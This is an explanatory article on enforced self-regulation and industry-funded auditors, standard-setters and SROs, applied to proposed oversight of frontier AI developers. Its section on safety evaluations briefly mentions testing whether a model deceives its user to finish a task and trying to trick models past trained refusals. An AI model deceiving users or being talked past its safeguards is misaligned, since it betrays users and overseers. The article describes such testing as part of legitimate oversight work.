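# Enforced self-regulation by industry-funded standard-setters and auditors

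## Who writes the rules, who checks them and who pays

Under enforced self-regulation, firms, or an association of firms, write and police rules for their own conduct, while the state approves those rules and can punish anyone who breaks them. The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite proposed it in *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982) as an alternative to detailed government rules, which he thought slow and costly, and to trusting companies to regulate themselves, which he thought naive.

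Enforced self-regulation is one kind of arrangement in which private bodies do work that most people associate with government. Accreditors decide which American colleges meet a minimum standard, accountants audit listed companies, and a private body disciplines American stockbrokers. In each case, much of the money comes from the firms or institutions being overseen, and this funding is the source of most of the disagreement about these arrangements.

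The same disagreement has now arisen over artificial intelligence (AI). OpenAI said in September 2026 that the biggest AI companies were working on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Citing The Information, Stan (2026) describes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* a plan modelled on the stockbrokers' regulator but without government oversight.

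### Four jobs

The term "self-regulation" is used loosely. Ogus (1997), in *Self-Regulation*, applies it to everything from private arrangements that make no use of law to systems in which the state enforces rules that it has delegated to others. The Professional Standards Councils (2021), Australian bodies concerned with regulating professions, describe a similar range, from any rule that a non-governmental actor imposes to a rule that the regulated firm creates and enforces itself. People who disagree about whether self-regulation works may therefore have different institutions in mind.

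*The Possibilities and Limits of Self-regulation* distinguishes between creating rules, enforcing them and punishing those who break them, and notes that the state sometimes keeps the power to punish while handing over the rest. Paying for the system is a fourth job, which need not fall to whoever does the other three. Five common arrangements divide these jobs as follows.

| Arrangement | Who writes the rules | Who checks compliance | Who punishes breaches | Who pays |
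|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public regulator | The legislature and a government agency | Government inspectors | The agency and the courts | Taxpayers, or the industry through a compulsory charge |
| Voluntary self-regulation | The firms or their association | The firms themselves, or the association's staff | At most the association, by criticism or expulsion | The firms |
| Enforced self-regulation | The firms or their association, with the state's approval | The firms' or association's own inspectors, whom a government agency audits | The firm disciplines its staff; the state can prosecute | Mostly the firms |
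| Self-regulatory organization (SRO) under a government agency | The SRO, under the agency's supervision | The SRO's examiners | The SRO, with the agency behind it | Member firms |
| Client-paid audit under a legal mandate | The government, or a private body whose rules the law adopts | An auditor whom the firm chooses | A public authority, if it acts on the auditor's report | The firm under audit |

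These types are simplified, and real systems combine features of several rows. Writers on the professions also use other terms. In *Regulatory structures*, Chellew and Kingsford Smith use "co-regulation" where a professional association has a formal role in legislation, and "meta-regulation" where the state works more indirectly, through several tiers or broad principles. Both overlap with the middle rows of the table.

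The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry association founded in 2023, is an example of voluntary self-regulation. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, member firms fund it through fees and their representatives sit on its operating board. Its mandates are to identify best practices and support standards, to advance the science of AI safety and security, and to help companies, governments and researchers share information. The Forum therefore helps write rules, but its mandates do not include inspecting members or punishing them, which it leaves to others.

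A self-regulatory organization (SRO) writes the rules, checks that its members follow them and pays for both. The usual example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private membership body for US brokerage firms. US federal law makes FINRA responsible for supervising its members, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), oversees its work. Members' fees supply most of its income, according to FINRA's *2026 Industry Snapshot*. If the planned AI authority goes ahead without government oversight, it would sit nearer to voluntary self-regulation than to FINRA in the table.

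As Braithwaite first described it, enforced self-regulation puts the inspectors inside each company. A government agency works mostly to ensure that those inspectors are independent and tough, and spends less effort inspecting factories or laboratories itself. A legally required audit paid for by the client gives private parties much less control, because the rules and any penalties come from outside the firm. But the firm chooses the auditor who decides whether it has kept the rules, and a public authority that relies on the auditor's report may never learn of a breach the auditor leaves out.

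Private overseers in this field usually go by one of three names. A standard-setter writes the requirements that others use to judge a firm or product. An accreditor certifies a whole institution, such as a college or hospital, and usually gets its income from the dues and fees those institutions pay. A third-party auditor is an outside organization that checks a firm against a standard and reports the result. One body can fill more than one of these roles, and the quality of each depends on the others. For example, a strict auditor applying a weak standard will still issue clean reports.

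### Dues, fees and levies

An industry can fund its overseer through membership dues, client fees or a levy. The difference that matters most for the overseer's independence is how easily a firm can stop paying.

A firm can stop paying dues to an industry body by leaving it. The strength of that threat depends partly on what the firm would lose. Where membership is voluntary, leaving may only embarrass the firm. Where the law makes membership a condition of doing business, a firm that leaves has to close, so its dues work much like a tax. The threat also depends on the number of members. A body with three members paying equal dues loses a third of its income when one leaves, while a body with three thousand loses almost nothing. This is relevant to AI, where only a few companies build the most capable systems.

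Client fees are the easiest funding to withdraw because they go to a particular auditor for a particular piece of work. A company that dislikes its auditor's findings can hire a different auditor next time, even where the law requires an audit. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) see a significant risk that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they evaluate will end up "rubber stamping", and add that the bias toward the client can be unconscious. Even an auditor who isn't corrupt can end up doing this by resolving every close call the client's way.

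A levy is a compulsory charge on every firm in an industry to fund the industry's overseer. No single firm can withhold it, so a company owes the same amount after a damning report as before. Some financial pressure remains, because firms acting together can still lobby for a lower rate. Someone must also decide who hands out the money, and most of the benefit is lost if the companies collect the levy and then each choose an auditor to spend it on.

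Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to client fees for AI auditing, including industry-wide levies, payment by insurers, payment by business customers in high-stakes sectors, and regulator-administered funds. They think even a small levy could in some cases pay for a large expansion of AI auditing. They do not recommend any of them because, they say, there is little empirical evidence about how well the models work. They report that at the start of 2026, a mix of philanthropy and payments from AI companies supported the organizations that assess AI.

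Companies can withhold access as well as money. An outsider needs the developer's permission to examine an unreleased AI model, and Brundage and colleagues point out that assessors who hope to see the next model may feel some pressure to go easy on the current one. A levy would pay assessors' salaries, but a law or a binding contract would also have to guarantee them access.

### Two races to the bottom

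A race to the bottom is a decline in strictness caused by competition. The term covers two processes that people often confuse, one among regulated firms and one among the bodies that certify them.

The regulated firm that spends least on safety saves time or money, and its rivals feel obliged to follow. Suppose one AI developer tests each new model for eight weeks, while a competitor tests for only two and reaches customers first. The slower developer then cuts its testing to two weeks.

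Lenient certifiers win business from strict ones. Suppose an auditor refuses to pass a factory's emissions, and the factory hires a more lenient auditor the following year. Other auditors see that strictness can lose them clients, and they start to become more lenient too.

The factory in the second example is auditor shopping, which means choosing the auditor, accreditor or standard-setter that one expects to be most lenient. This is possible only where firms have a choice, so a sole public regulator, or an SRO that every firm must join, cannot lose business to a rival, though it may be lenient for other reasons.

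The distinction matters because a remedy for one race can worsen the other. If only some companies submit to audits, the responsible ones bear a cost that the others avoid, which is one reason Brundage and colleagues want wide participation. A law requiring every company to be audited would remove that disadvantage, but it would also create customers who want a certificate but not scrutiny, and auditors willing to serve them. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that bringing more companies under audit increases demand for auditing and can also encourage auditors to do poor work quickly. They expect quality standards to reduce this tension but not eliminate it.

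### Testing a model and auditing a company

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. A model is the trained program, and a system is the model plus the software around it, such as a chat interface, filters and web search. Brundage and colleagues count a model or system as "frontier" if its performance is no more than a year behind the best available. They include companies that train models from scratch or substantially extend the abilities of existing ones, but not the many firms that only build products on another company's model. The Frontier Model Forum similarly counts a model as frontier if it outperforms all others that have been in wide use for at least twelve months.

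Under both definitions, which companies count as frontier developers changes as the technology advances. A company that doesn't keep up can stop qualifying, and a newcomer can start to qualify. Any body that oversees "frontier developers" therefore needs a way to decide repeatedly which companies it oversees, and the companies that fund it will have an interest in those decisions.

In a safety evaluation, an evaluator gives a model or system tasks related to some danger and scores its responses. The evaluator often has access only through an interface that accepts questions and returns answers. Some evaluations measure capability, such as whether the model can find and exploit a software flaw or give real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. Others measure propensity, or how the model tends to behave, such as whether it deceives its user when deception would help it finish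 a task. Evaluators also test safeguards by trying to trick a model into giving help that its developer has trained it to refuse.

The result describes one version of the model under the conditions of the test. Developers often change their products, sometimes without giving outsiders early access to the new version, so a finding can be out of date within weeks. Even a thorough test of the model's answers cannot show some important facts, such as whether a thief could copy the model from the company's servers.

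In an audit, as Brundage and colleagues define it, a qualified party systematically examines an organization's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its statements are accurate, that it meets the applicable standards, or both. An auditor of a frontier AI developer could read records of how the company trained its models and made safety decisions, interview staff, check its information security and look at systems it uses internally and has never released. Test results would be part of the evidence.

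A developer might promise to release no model until its safety team has approved it. Testing the model may reveal that it is dangerous, but not whether the safety team approved it or whether managers pressured the team to meet a launch date. An auditor with access to the developer's records and staff might find out. The proposal uses the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of judging a whole organization by one isolated part, such as a model that did well in a test.

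Audits also differ in how much they take on trust. At the proposal's lower levels of assurance, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them; at the highest, which is not yet feasible, they could rule out serious deception. As of January 2026, most outside work on frontier AI was still testing of models and systems, so when a developer announces that independent experts have examined its model, they have usually done something narrower than an audit. According to the proposal, there was no known explicit third-party assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture. The proposal also suggests that outsiders confirmed few specific claims partly because companies had made few that were specific enough to confirm.

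### The question in dispute

Supporters of enforced self-regulation think that a body funded by an industry can be strict with it, provided that a public authority has the power to overrule, replace or punish that body (a government backstop). Sceptics expect capture, in which an overseer comes to serve those it oversees instead of the public, and they doubt that a distant agency will notice in time.

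Few people on either side would give the same answer for every arrangement in the table. An auditor whom the client can dismiss is in a different position from an SRO that no broker can leave, although industry pays for both. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published in July 2026, argues that design choices will decide whether a FINRA-style body for frontier AI would be effective. The choices most in dispute are who selects the overseer, whether a firm can stop paying, whether the government can step in, and whether certifiers compete for business.

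Strictness is also hard to observe. A strict overseer finds breaches, reports them and makes sure they have consequences, even when the offender is one of its largest funders. Counting penalties does not measure this, because an industry with few penalties may be well behaved or badly watched. In the most informative studies, someone independent measured how firms actually behaved and compared the results with what the paid overseer had reported.

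## The case for enforced self-regulation

Government inspectors can visit only a fraction of workplaces, and Braithwaite expected coverage to stay unsatisfactory even if legislatures raised inspection budgets. Companies can check themselves far more often, and some already do, but they tend to ignore findings that would cost them money. His 1982 proposal would keep the company's inspectors but stop management from quietly overruling them.

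### The 1982 model, step by step

The government first orders each company to write rules for its own operations. Citizens' groups can comment on the draft before a regulatory agency approves it or sends it back as too weak. The agency must work within minimum standards set by the legislature. For coal mining, Braithwaite suggested that the legislature could tell the agency to use its approvals to halve deaths and injuries by a certain year.

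The company then sets up and pays for an internal compliance group, which inspects its operations and recommends discipline for staff who break the rules. When government inspectors audit the group, they look especially at how many violators the company has punished. They still make occasional spot inspections, and they directly inspect any firm too small to support a compliance group.

Unlike ordinary corporate inspectors, the director of the compliance group must tell the agency if managers refuse to correct a violation or discipline the people responsible. A director who fails to do so commits a crime. The group's routine reports stay confidential as long as the company follows its inspectors' advice, because Braithwaite thought inspectors would write less frankly if they expected officials to read everything. The agency can still prosecute if it independently discovers a violation that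 the company has hidden and left uncorrected.

Finally, breaking the approved rules is an offence, even though the company wrote them. Braithwaite illustrated this with accounting. Many countries require "true and fair" accounts, but the phrase is so vague that a company can usually find an eminent accountant to defend what it has done. If the company had to write precise accounting rules, have an agency approve them and show them to investors, a prosecutor would only need to prove that it had broken its own rules.

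### Why a company's own inspectors might do better

Rules written for one company can be shorter and more exact than rules meant to fit every company. They can also bypass disputes between agencies. Health officials wanted some Australian meat-packing houses to wash their floors regularly, while safety officials wanted the floors dry because workers carried knives. Braithwaite thought that each slaughterhouse could consult its employees and propose its own solution, and that officials would accept this more readily than a national compromise.

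Company rules can also change faster. When researchers discover that an industrial chemical causes cancer, a general regulation may take years because every affected industry objects to a different part of it. Under the 1982 model, all the companies would have to write stricter rules immediately. Those with adequate drafts would follow their new rules while the agency negotiated with the rest. An agency could also let one company try a better method without worrying that every other company would demand the same exemption.

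The case for better inspection rests mainly on evidence from the drug industry. At one Australian subsidiary of an American company, three inspectors from headquarters arrived unannounced twice a year and stayed for more than a week. The government health department sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew the date in advance. Company inspectors could also use methods that government inspectors had no legal authority to use. For example, a quality manager who suspected his laboratory of recording weak drugs as full strength slipped understrength samples into the tests to see whether anyone would report them.

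Braithwaite expected the reporting duty to settle most disputes before they reached the agency. Allied Chemical earned about $600,000 a year from the pesticide Kepone, but polluting the James River with it cost the company almost $30 million in fines, legal fees, settlements and voluntary payments. Braithwaite had little doubt that managers would have fixed the problem if a compliance director had told them about it and threatened to report it to the environmental regulator.

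Another argument for enforced self-regulation is that the company pays for most of the inspection, so taxpayers pay less and the price of the product comes closer to what it costs society. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) point out in *Responsive Regulation*, however, that a legislature short of money may choose self-regulation even where public inspection would be cheaper overall, because the expense no longer appears in the government's budget.

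Much of this evidence comes from interviews with more than 200 senior executives at fifty multinational companies, and the best examples come from the more reputable drug makers. These examples show that company inspectors can be more thorough than government inspectors, but they are weaker evidence of how an average company would behave if the law forced it to appoint inspectors. Drug makers also had a commercial reason to be strict, because defective products bring lawsuits and drive customers away. That reason is weaker where the harm falls on people who never buy the product.

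### Precedents in aviation, mining and pharmaceuticals

Braithwaite knew of no complete scheme in operation, but found examples of each half of the model. In aviation, governments enforced rules that companies had written. Before flying a new route, an airline proposed its altitudes, flight path and survival equipment, and the national authority approved them. In Australia, an airline that broke its approved rules could lose its licence, and individuals could go to prison.

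Officials were not always careful when granting approval. An Air New Zealand aircraft crashed in Antarctica with 257 people aboard, and a major issue in the inquiry was the breach of approved rules on minimum altitude. Braithwaite attributed the crash partly to officials who had not examined an unusual route closely enough.

American mining law allowed a mine operator to replace a federal safety standard with its own method if the method protected miners at least as well. The government had granted about 600 such requests since 1977, and each took roughly three days of an official's time. Operators also wrote their own plans for supporting mine roofs, and courts convicted several companies partly because they had departed from approved plans. An official of the Vanhoose Coal Company received sixty days in jail after a roof fall killed one miner and injured another. As far as Braithwaite knew,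 nobody else in management had gone to prison for breaking rules of this kind.

Mining also gave him his best evidence that an agency can approve thousands of private rulebooks without being overwhelmed. Once the system had settled down, most plans took only a couple of days to approve. But about 90 percent of the dust-control submissions were agency questionnaires that companies had filled in. This kept the work manageable, though it also suggests that most mines had little interest in writing their own rules.

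The drug industry supplied the other half of the model, in which the government supervises a company's internal compliance staff. In 1978, after allegations that companies had replaced animals that fell ill during drug tests, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required every drug-testing laboratory to have a quality assurance unit. The unit had to report to management, so that executives could not later claim ignorance. Companies objected that the units would stop being frank if the FDA read their findings, and the FDA agreed not to ask for them in routine inspections. The FDA could therefore check that a laboratory's compliance system worked, but would not routinely learn what it had found. Braithwaite's duty to report overruled advice was meant to address this problem.

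### What Braithwaite conceded

Braithwaite listed nine objections to his own model and thought he could answer most of them. He expected, for example, that junior officials could approve routine rules cheaply, and he noted that American courts already recognized some private rules. He had less of an answer to two of the objections.

Companies would write their rules in ways that helped them evade the spirit of the law, and their lawyers would spend longer on the wording than any official could. Braithwaite admitted he had no satisfactory answer to this. He suspected that simple rules, even those written by the companies themselves, would be harder to evade than complicated ones, but said only evidence could settle the matter.

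The other difficulty is keeping the compliance group independent. Braithwaite proposed that its director should answer to the chief executive or a committee of outside directors, rather than to plant or sales managers, who are most tempted to release a doubtful batch. In companies with several divisions, senior compliance staff would hire, dismiss and reward staff in the compliance groups below them. Compliance directors might sign a declaration every quarter that the company had either corrected or reported every violation, and the company might have to explain to the agency why it had dismissed a compliance director. He accepted that executives could still punish inspectors by giving them small budgets and bad offices or refusing them travel.

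He also expected local deals between companies and officials to be too cosy in some areas. He thought the maximum level of coal dust should be national and non-negotiable, and that a mine that could not meet it should close. So the model was never meant to replace all public rules. It allows private rules, but only within public limits that somebody has to keep from becoming too weak.

### The enforcement pyramid

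Ten years later, Ayres and Braithwaite made enforced self-regulation part of a larger theory. Under responsive regulation, the regulator starts with persuasion and becomes tougher or gentler depending on how the firm behaves. They wanted to get past a long argument between people who thought only punishment worked on business and people who preferred cooperation.

Their enforcement pyramid arranges the regulator's responses in order of severity. At the base, where most enforcement happens, an inspector explains the problem and tries to persuade the firm to fix it. If that fails, the agency sends a warning letter. The next steps are a civil fine and then a criminal prosecution. A firm that still resists faces a temporary shutdown or the suspension of its licence, and at the top it loses the licence permanently. A firm that starts to comply moves back down. The exact steps vary by industry.

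The severe sanction at the top strengthens a polite request at the bottom, because a manager who knows that refusal leads step by step towards closure has a reason to settle early, even if the inspector never mentions closure. Ayres and Braithwaite cite Chester Bowles, an American wartime price official, who concluded from experience that 20 percent of firms would obey any rule unconditionally and 5 percent would try to evade it. The other 75 percent would probably obey, but only if the threat to punish the dishonest 5 percent was credible.

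A regulator needs moderate penalties in the middle of the pyramid as much as severe ones at the top. An agency whose only real power is to take a television station off the air will almost never use it, because the public would find the penalty excessive for most offences. Broadcasters know this, so they can ignore the threat. In *The Regulatory State and Beyond*, Scott calls an arrangement with a large gap above the warning stage a "broken pyramid". He contrasts it with Ireland's 2007 consumer protection law, which gives the regulator several steps between advice and prosecution, including written undertakings, compliance notices and fixed penalties.

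Ayres and Braithwaite argue against punishing every breach because routine punishment wastes money on litigation and teaches firms to look for loopholes. It can also insult managers who were trying to comply. In Braithwaite's studies of nursing homes, some managers cared mostly about profit and others mostly about residents, and the same manager could behave differently from one month to the next. Regulators who start with persuasion can appeal to managers who want to do the right thing, and use the threat of escalation to deal with those who don't.

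They describe a second pyramid for whole industries, which starts with self-regulation. If an industry abuses that freedom, the government moves to enforced self-regulation, then to direct regulation with discretionary punishment, and finally to direct regulation with automatic punishment. This threatens the industry association as well as the firm, so an association that fears stricter laws has a reason to discipline members whose behaviour might provoke them.

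The book's evidence for the pyramid is suggestive at best. Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky had earlier studied 96 Australian regulators and found a group that had enormous powers but hardly ever used them. That pattern fits the theory, but it could also mean that the agencies were timid. Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledge that the data could not show how well the agencies achieved their goals.

### When cooperation pays

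Part of their argument comes from game theory. The political scientist John Scholz had described regulation as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains in the short run by exploiting the other, although both would do better by cooperating. The firm chooses to comply in good faith or evade, and the agency chooses to be flexible or to enforce every rule strictly, which Scholz calls deterrence. Suppose the firm's payoffs in each round are as follows.

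| | Agency is flexible | Agency uses deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | 3 | 0 |
| Firm evades | 5 | 1 |

If the two sides meet only once, the firm does better by evading whatever the agency does, since 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Repeated meetings can change this, depending on the firm's discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a payoff in the next round is worth to the firm today. δ is lower if the firm is impatient or doubts that there will be a next round.

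Suppose first that the agency responds to any evasion with permanent deterrence. A firm that always complies earns 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − δ) today. A firm that evades earns 5 once and then 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Compliance is at least as good if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), which gives δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

Ayres and Braithwaite prefer a more forgiving strategy called tit-for-tat, in which the agency copies the firm's last move. This also lets the firm evade once for 5, comply in the next round for 0 while the agency punishes it, and then return to normal. Over those two rounds it gets 5, compared with 3 + 3δ for complying throughout. Compliance is at least as good only if 3 + 3δ ≥ 5, or δ ≥ 2/3. The firm therefore has to care more about the future for the threat to deter it than it would under a less forgiving strategy. Ayres and Braithwaite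 accept forgiveness partly because they think vindictive punishment of firms that now comply would make the state look illegitimate.

If a firm values future money as highly as present money, δ is the probability of another round. A value of 0.5 means the firm expects one more encounter on average, and 2/3 means it expects two. A nursing home that inspectors visit every year or two can meet these conditions fairly easily, but they are much harder to meet for a firm that expects to sell its business, go bankrupt or leave the industry soon.

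A winner-take-all contest causes a different problem by raising the reward for evading. Suppose that cutting corners lets a firm win a market, so the payoff from evading rises from 5 to 20. Permanent deterrence then works only if δ is at least 17/19, or about 0.89. Tit-for-tat cannot work, since 3 + 3δ never exceeds 6, which is less than 20. An AI developer that believed the next model would decide who dominated the industry would be in roughly this position, even if it expected to deal with the same regulator for decades.

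A harsher penalty would help, since lowering the punishment payoff from 1 to −14 would bring the threshold for permanent deterrence back to 0.5. But a company can close or go bankrupt, which limits how much the state can take from it afterwards. For offences too lucrative to deter, Ayres and Braithwaite recommend incapacitation, which makes further offences impossible, for example by withdrawing a licence. In a winner-take-all contest, the regulator would probably have to act before the firm collected the prize, so persuasion followed by slow escalation would be a poor fit.

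### Tripartism as a guard against capture

Cooperation needs the same people to deal with one another repeatedly, but this also makes capture easier, because corrupt or cosy relationships need repeated contact too. Agencies often rotate inspectors to prevent capture, but rotation also removes the familiarity that lets an inspector trust a good firm.

Ayres and Braithwaite propose tripartism, which brings in a public-interest group as a third party. The group gets all the information that the regulator has, takes part in negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and can sue or prosecute under the same law as the regulator. In a factory, for example, an elected union safety representative could accompany the government inspector, receive the report and bring a case if the inspector wrongly declined to.

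With those powers, a firm gains little by capturing the regulator alone. If five groups could each bring a case, the firm would have to capture all five as well as the agency. Even then, new groups could form, or members could replace the captured leaders. The right to prosecute matters even if nobody uses it, because officials and managers have more reason to listen to someone who can take them to court.

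The groups could also cause problems. Some might prefer a dramatic court case to a sensible compromise, and Ayres and Braithwaite discuss Scholz's study of 34 US states, which found that labour involvement was associated with less effective workplace safety enforcement. They point out that Scholz measured involvement by the number of complaints workers filed, which is very different from taking part in negotiations. They think groups without real influence are more likely to seek symbolic victories, so giving them influence should make them more reasonable. But they describe their case for tripartism as purely theoretical. It also depends on the group having enough money and technical knowledge to follow the negotiations, which would be difficult in a field where the regulated companies employ most of the experts.

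### Objections to responsive regulation

Lawyers object that a responsive regulator treats similar breaches differently, advising one firm and fining another depending on an official's opinion of each firm's attitude. Scott replies that agencies can publish their enforcement policies and records, which would make their decisions more predictable and easier to challenge. This seems to answer the charge of secrecy well, but it is less clear that it answers the charge of unequal treatment, because treating similar breaches differently is built into the theory.

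Robert Baldwin and Julia Black argued in 2008 for "really responsive regulation". As Scott describes their work, they wanted regulators to consider how firms understand enforcement, the institutions around them and the limits of the regulator's own tools, as well as how a firm responds to one inspector. Some firms, for instance, fear bad publicity more than a fine, so they may not rank penalties in the same order as the regulator. Consumers and campaign groups may also influence a firm more than the regulator does.

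Ayres and Braithwaite could accept much of this, since they say that the best strategy depends on context and that responsive regulation is more an attitude than a fixed program. In practice, though, a regulator that adapts to each firm's way of thinking needs more information and discretion, and both make it more dependent on the firm.

The Australian legal scholar Christine Parker described a political problem she called the compliance trap. Persuasion works partly by convincing managers that the offence is wrong. Where the law lacks political support, as she argued Australia's rules against cartels did, businesses see firm enforcement as unfair and lobby against the regulator. If the regulator then softens its approach to protect itself, it stops telling firms that the conduct is wrong. Tripartism partly addresses this problem because public-interest groups can defend a regulator under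 attack, but they may be too weak to do so if most politicians side with the industry.

Parker and Vibeke Lehmann Nielsen later tested the theory using Australian businesses' accounts of their dealings with the competition regulator. They separated tit-for-tat enforcement from a version based on dialogue and repairing harm, and found only partial support for the theory. Such surveys are also limited by what businesses are willing to report about themselves. This is one reason to consider other studies, such as Jodi Short and Michael Toffel's on whether government surveillance makes self-policing more than symbolic.

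### When an association or an auditor takes the firm's place

The 1982 model deals with one firm at a time. Ayres and Braithwaite use the term "coregulation" for self-regulation by an industry association with some government oversight or approval. Their examples include the British system for financial services in the 1980s, in which industry bodies did most of the rule-making and enforcement but the government could rewrite the rules. Many of the arguments for the 1982 model change when an association does the regulating instead of the individual firm.

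An association can check many more firms than a government can. In 1968 the National Association of Securities Dealers, the forerunner of FINRA, inspected 45 percent of its members. In 1969 the SEC inspected 5.5 percent of the dealers outside the association. These figures don't measure how strict the inspectors were.

Competitors may also know things that officials do not. Braithwaite describes two companies that tested a rival's drug, MER/29, and found it dangerous. They told only the manufacturer, which ignored them. Braithwaite thought an industry body able to receive the results might have prevented the disaster that followed.

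When an association writes common rules for its members, much of the benefit of tailoring rules to each company is lost. The association has to find wording that suits members with different products and interests, which brings back the slow bargaining that Braithwaite wanted to avoid. Its inspectors also know less than a company's own staff about where to look. In the 1982 model, the compliance director must tell the state when managers overrule the compliance group. In an association, a board of member firms may overrule the inspectors, so the law would have to require the association's staff to report their own board.

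The repeated game also changes because an association expects to deal with the government for many years, even if some of its members will not survive that long. It therefore has more reason to protect the industry's reputation. A member with a short horizon may still be tempted by a quick gain, and the association can deter it only with a large enough penalty. However, formal models of self-regulation suggest that members may prefer an association that does not monitor them too closely.

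An outside auditor has the opposite mix of strengths and weaknesses. Plant managers do not control the auditor's office or career, and an auditor who works for several companies can compare them. A legislature could copy Braithwaite's reporting duty by making it a crime for auditors to conceal violations that management refuses to correct. It could also require a company that changes auditors to explain why to the regulator.

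It would be harder to copy his rule that compliance staff, not the managers they inspect, should control an inspector's pay and promotion. If an auditor calls a doubtful case compliant to keep the client, there is no violation to report.

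## The case that industry-funded bodies police weakly

Sceptics of industry funding argue that ordinary commercial incentives often make leniency the better choice, even for honest auditors and association staff. Economists have formally modelled several of these incentives. Their models show the conditions that weak policing requires, though not how common it is.

### The auditor's calculation

Suppose an auditor earns $1 million a year from a client, expects to keep the client for five more years, and then finds a serious breach. Clients who receive an adverse report leave half the time, so an honest report costs the auditor on average

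0.5 × 5 × $1 million = $2.5 million.

A false pass costs nothing unless someone discovers it. If discovery would cost the auditor $20 million in damages, fines and lost business, and q is the probability of discovery, leniency pays when

q × $20 million < $2.5 million, which gives q < 12.5%.

The threshold depends heavily on how free the client is to leave. If every client left after an adverse report, the threshold would double to 25%. If a public authority assigned auditors for a fixed term and the client could not end the contract, the auditor would lose no income by reporting a breach, and so would have no financial reason to hide one, however small the chance of discovery.

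Most of what the auditor stands to lose is the income from its other clients. Suppose each of them is also worth $1 million a year for five years, and four out of five leave after a scandal. An auditor with six clients then loses $20 million from four of the other five, so leniency still pays if the chance of discovery is below 12.5%. An auditor with 600 clients loses about $2.4 billion, so leniency pays only if the chance is below about 0.1%. An auditor that worked only for frontier AI developers would have a client count much closer to six than to 600.

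A firm's size gives less protection than this suggests if one partner makes the decision. A partner in the larger firm may handle six clients and earn a bonus that depends on keeping them. The calculation also depends on clients leaving a discredited auditor. Clients who want a certificate without scrutiny may stay as long as the government accepts its reports.

Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, model credit rating agencies, which judge how likely an investment is to default. The issuer selling the investment pays the agency only if the issuer chooses to publish the rating, so an unfavourable rating earns the agency nothing. In their model, the agency inflates the rating whenever the fee is larger than the expected damage to its reputation.

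In Bolton and colleagues' model, half of all investments are good and never default. Suppose a rating agency judges correctly 90 percent of the time and bad investments default 20 percent of the time. An investment the agency privately considers bad then has a 0.9 × 0.2 = 18 percent chance of defaulting and exposing a false rating. If the agency's reputation is worth $20 million, lying has an expected cost of $3.6 million, so it isn't worthwhile for a $2 million fee. In a boom, when perhaps only 5 percent of bad investments default, the expected cost falls to $0.9 million, and lying for the same fee becomes worthwhile. Bolton and colleagues therefore predict more rating inflation in good times, and more for large or repeat issuers.

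They also assume that after a default, investors can always tell whether the agency lied or made an honest mistake, an assumption they admit is somewhat extreme. In practice, a lenient auditor can usually say the case was difficult, which further lowers the expected penalty for leniency.

### What members want from their own regulator

*Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) shows that members may want a self-regulatory organization to be lenient even when no firm can leave it and all the members are honest.

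Their model concerns brokers who invest money for customers. Suppose an investment returns either $200 or $20, and only the broker sees which. A broker who gets $200 could report $20 and pocket the other $180. With no investigations, the customer can make honesty worthwhile only by promising the broker a success fee of $180. If someone investigates a third of all low reports, and a broker who has lied loses everything, cheating is worth $120 on average, so a fee of $120 is enough. If someone investigates two thirds, the fee falls to $60. (This leaves out brokers' dislike of risk, which the full model includes and which would lower the fees further.)

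Stricter policing therefore lowers the income of brokers who never intended to cheat. Brokers compete for customers, but the SRO sets a single investigation rate for all of them, which gives the group market power that no broker has alone. The SRO investigates less often than customers would choose, though it will not necessarily stop altogether, since high fees would drive customers to put their money elsewhere.

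The SRO's choice changes when the government can also investigate brokers. In *Self-regulation and Meta-regulation*, Van Koten (2018) gives a numerical example in which a government investigation costs four times as much as one by the SRO. The percentages below are the share of low reports that each body investigates. Each cell lists the payoff to members first, then the payoff to customers.

| | Government: none | Government: 32% | Government: 67% |
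|---|---|---|---|
| SRO: none | 10, 1 | 14, 4 | 8, 6 |
| SRO: 32% | 17, 7 | 10, 9 | 0, 7 |
| SRO: 67% | 11, 13 | 0, 10 | 0, 9 |

If the government never acts, the SRO investigates 32 percent, which gives its members a payoff of 17. Customers would prefer 67 percent. Now suppose the government sees what the SRO does before deciding how much to investigate itself. If the SRO does nothing, the government investigates 67 percent and the members get 8. If the SRO investigates 32 percent, the government adds another 32 percent, because that raises customers' payoff from 7 to 9, and the members get 10. If the SRO investigates 67 percent, the government has no reason to step in and the members get 11. That is the most they can get, so the SRO investigates 67 percent and the government never has to investigate.

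This only works if the government knows how strict the SRO is before it decides whether to act. Van Koten studies what happens if the government finds out only afterwards. The SRO could then announce that it will investigate 67 percent but investigate only 32 percent, which would give its members 17 instead of 11. A government that expects this will investigate for itself, and the SRO's best response is then to do nothing. Members get 8 and customers get 6, which is less than either would get if the government could trust the SRO's announcement.

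People who play these games for money behave much as the theory predicts. Van Koten and Ortmann (2016), in *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight*, tested the version in which the SRO moves first, and their results supported the predictions of DeMarzo and colleagues. In the 2018 study, 216 participants in Prague played either the SRO or the government, and both sides chose at the same time. By the last few of ten rounds in the main version, the government was doing all the investigating in 75 to 85 percent of pairs. The experiments confirm the reasoning for the payoffs they assign, but they can't show that real SROs face similar payoffs. Van Koten suggests a fairly light remedy, in which the government checks whether the SRO does what it announced and punishes it if it doesn't.

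The model makes two assumptions that favour self-regulation. One is that the government wants what customers want and would carry out its threat, which may not be true of an agency that is short of staff or close to the industry. The other is that the people who might be harmed are customers who can buy elsewhere. People who live next to a chemical plant cannot protect themselves that way, so an association of chemical companies would have even less reason to be strict on their behalf.

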